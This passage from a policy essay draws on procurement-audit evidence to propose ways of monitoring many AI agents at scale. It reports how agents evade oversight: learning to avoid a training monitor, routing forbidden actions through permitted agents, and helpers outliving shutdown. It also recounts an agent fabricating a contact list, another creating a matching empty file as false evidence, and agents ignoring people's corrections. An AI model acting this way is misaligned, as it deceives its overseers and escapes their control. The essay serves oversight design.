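To estimate misses across all runs, reviewers can oversample the risky ones and correct for the oversampling with weights, as in the Ukrainian food-price study. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that divides the cases into groups and then oversamples within each. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On credit-default data,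 the gain was only about 40%. The method needs a rough idea of where the errors are, and a monitor's misses are runs it scored as safe, so an operator would do better to weight the sample by what each run had access to than by the monitor's score.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent's ordinary work never takes it into a situation, collecting more of the same logs won't show how it behaves there. Auditors have to create the situation themselves.

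### Send people no more alerts than they can read

Auditors in Brazil and Ukraine received many more flags than they opened. The counts come from official records and are among the firmest findings here. However, nobody has tested whether auditors catch more wrongdoing when they receive fewer flags.

With 500 reviews for a million runs a day, the company can send reviewers alerts on at most 0.05% of runs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also ties the alert threshold to review capacity, but it compares monitors at false-positive rates of up to 10%. At 10%, the company would get 100,000 false alerts a day, so a good benchmark result does little to help it choose a monitor. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends fixing a budget for false alarms and then choosing the threshold that detects the most within it. It also warns that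 one type of task can produce far more false alarms than the rest even when the total is within budget.

A serious drawback of basing the threshold on staffing is that it does not reflect how dangerous the agents are. If harmful runs doubled overnight, reviewers would still get 500 alerts. Reid and colleagues would therefore adjust the agents' work as well as the alerts. When the queue passed a set limit, the operator would slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, whereas an audit office cannot pause a country's purchasing while it catches up.

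Many alerts don't need to go to a person. When the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The software escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Publish precision and misses separately

Ukraine's high violation rates did not measure what its auditors had missed. The case for separate figures is strong because it depends mostly on arithmetic.

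The company in the example could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 80% while its reviewers found only 4% of the harmful runs. It should therefore count how many planted cases its reviewers recognise, as well as how many the monitor flags. Automated triage also needs more than one measure, because a system can reduce analysts' workload to zero by dismissing every alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tested AI systems on 1,247 computer-security alerts, says that the share of alerts sent to analysts should be read together with the share of attacks missed.

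A published miss rate can also mislead, because an operator can improve it by planting easier cases. Having an outside tester pick the cases would solve this. A company that admits to missing 17% of planted cases may also lose customers to one that doesn't publish its rate, and preventing that probably requires a disclosure rule that applies to every company.

### Hide the verdict from some reviewers

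The evidence for blind review is weak. Hiding the software's verdict made only a small difference in the Ukrainian food-price study, where the reviewer was a language model. Senegal's inspectors may have had good reasons for carrying out fewer of the algorithm's audits.

Still, a blind check takes little work. The company could mix 50 unflagged runs into the queue, remove the risk scores and see whether reviewers judge similar runs differently once they know which ones the monitor flagged. Reviewers could also judge runs without seeing the agent's own account of what it did. Anthropic removes this text from its classifier's input so that the agent's explanations can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when the input included the agent's messages and the tool results.

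Blind reviewers lose the most useful information in an alert, which is where to look in a log that may be very long. They would also see almost only clean runs, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold as the share of bags with targets fell from 50% to 1%. If the company replaced 50 of its 500 daily alerts with planted harmful runs, the share of harmful runs in the queue would rise from 0.8% to about 11%, but reviewers would find one fewer real case every two or three days. Planted cases also may not solve the problem. In the breast-screening study, they did no better than having two people read each scan.

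Airport screeners have worked with planted images of weapons for years, and many countries require this. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Planted agent runs could have the same problem.

### Let the people who see the errors repair the rules

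Ukraine's outdated indicators show what can happen when the auditors who see the errors can't change the rules. The agencies' letters document the failure well, but it is one wartime case. Brazil's CGU can itself switch off Alice's bad checks, though there are no published error rates to show how much this helps.

For agents, one team should have the authority to change the rules and the responsibility to retest them whenever the models or tasks change. Testing each agent alone isn't enough because, as Reid and colleagues explain, agents that are individually safe can still fail as a group. They suggest testing the whole system in a sandbox over many rounds, which is expensive because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

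A team under pressure to keep the agents working may repair the monitor by making it more lenient. An outside test can expose this. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic one set of attacks that had got past the Claude Code classifier and withheld another set. After Anthropic's changes, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A ministry could use old tenders to test its risk-scoring system in the same way.

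### Count what the monitor never sees

The best causal evidence in the procurement record comes from Chile, where audits pushed public bodies away from auctions. It is unclear whether agents would also move to less closely watched channels, since they don't fear a reprimand, but users who do fear one might move their agents' work there.

Before Anthropic made the classifier the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. If a quarter of the runs in the example bypassed the monitor and were no safer than the rest, the monitor's detection rate across all runs would be 60% instead of 80%.

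Agents can also leave the monitored route without anyone intending it. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent that lacks permission for an action can ask a permitted agent to take it, and how helper agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. Claude Code checks work when an agent hands it to a helper and again when the helper returns the results.

Monitoring every channel costs money and produces more false alarms, and evidence from Chile suggests that heavier checks can drive people away. Making the monitored route the easy one may work better. When Anthropic made the classifier the default, it stopped charging most subscribers for it, and the classifier interrupts them less than the old prompts did. Either way, an operator should publish the share of runs that no monitor reads, as Ukraine's Accounting Chamber publishes the share of purchases made outside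 the electronic procedures.

### Keep some monitors out of training

The procurement evidence for keeping monitoring criteria secret is mixed. Czech officials avoided a known legal limit, but that limit was not an alert threshold, and the Italian evidence on well-known red flags is weak. For AI agents, the stronger argument for secrecy is that training them against a monitor rewards whatever behavior the monitor misses.

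Reid and colleagues would keep safety monitors' scores and the content of messages between agents out of any training signal. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) hides the rules and checkpoints until the run ends, then compares them with logs the agents can't alter.

But a developer who finds misconduct will want to train it away, which requires using what the monitor found. The developer could use some monitors for training and reserve others for measurement. Suppose alerts from a training monitor fall by 90% after an update, while alerts from a reserved one fall by 20%. Much of the apparent improvement would then come from agents learning to avoid detection by the training monitor. The reserved monitor will also become less reliable if the developer keeps releasing whichever version scores best on it.

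Secrecy also prevents outside checks, like the one StateWatch made in Ukraine, that could expose bad rules. An operator could let an outside auditor inspect the rules while keeping them hidden from the agents and the people who train them.

### Make a confirmed alert lead to something

The best evidence for this recommendation comes from Brazil's lottery audits, which seem to have reduced corruption mainly through the threat of prosecution and similar penalties. The result is strong for mayors, but it may not carry over to AI agents, which have no careers to protect.

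The consequences should therefore fall on things the operator controls. Staff can reverse the action, withdraw the agent's access or stop using the model for that task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a further consequence for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Agents would deposit money before taking on risky work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Every agent would need a verified legal owner, so a person or company would ultimately bear the loss.

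At a precision of 0.8%, automatic penalties would fall on 125 clean runs for every harmful one, so any action with serious consequences has to wait for confirmation that the run was harmful. Fines also give operators a reason to hide incidents. Ukrainian buyers avoid a fine if they correct a violation that monitoring has found. A similar rule for operators who report their own agents might encourage them to keep reporting incidents.

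### Where proposals for whole populations of agents differ

The recent proposals all accept that people can't read everything agents do, but they disagree about where to assign reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs afterwards doesn't reliably catch errors. Reid and colleagues would leave routine, reversible actions to automated rules and send people only the consequential ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that close supervision could remove the main reason to use agents, which is that they work on their own. The procurement record supports early checks, since a tender is easier to fix before anyone signs, but it also shows how little 500 reviewers could do if they had to watch a million runs live. Sending reviewers only the irreversible actions seems the best compromise.

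The proposals also differ on how far to trust a mixture of monitors. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes using a varied group of simple audit agents to watch many agents at once for collusion. *Distributional AGI Safety* combines market rules, safety standards for each agent, human oversight and regulation, and says these layers should be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. That condition is doubtful, at least for the layers that rely on AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

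Agents built on different models can share errors too. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 public experiment in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model asked to look up the list created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Monitoring one run at a time might have shown only an agent looking for a file.

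For this reason, both Reid and colleagues and *Distributional AGI Safety* call for monitoring the whole population of agents. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations sharing an environment pool their data and report incidents to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* goes further and proposes a central register of agents and automatic circuit breakers that slow or halt trading when activity looks abnormal. Prozorro is a rough precedent for the shared record, since it puts the purchases of thousands of public bodies in one place. It made patterns across buyers visible to anyone who looked, but auditors eventually made little use of the official indicators.
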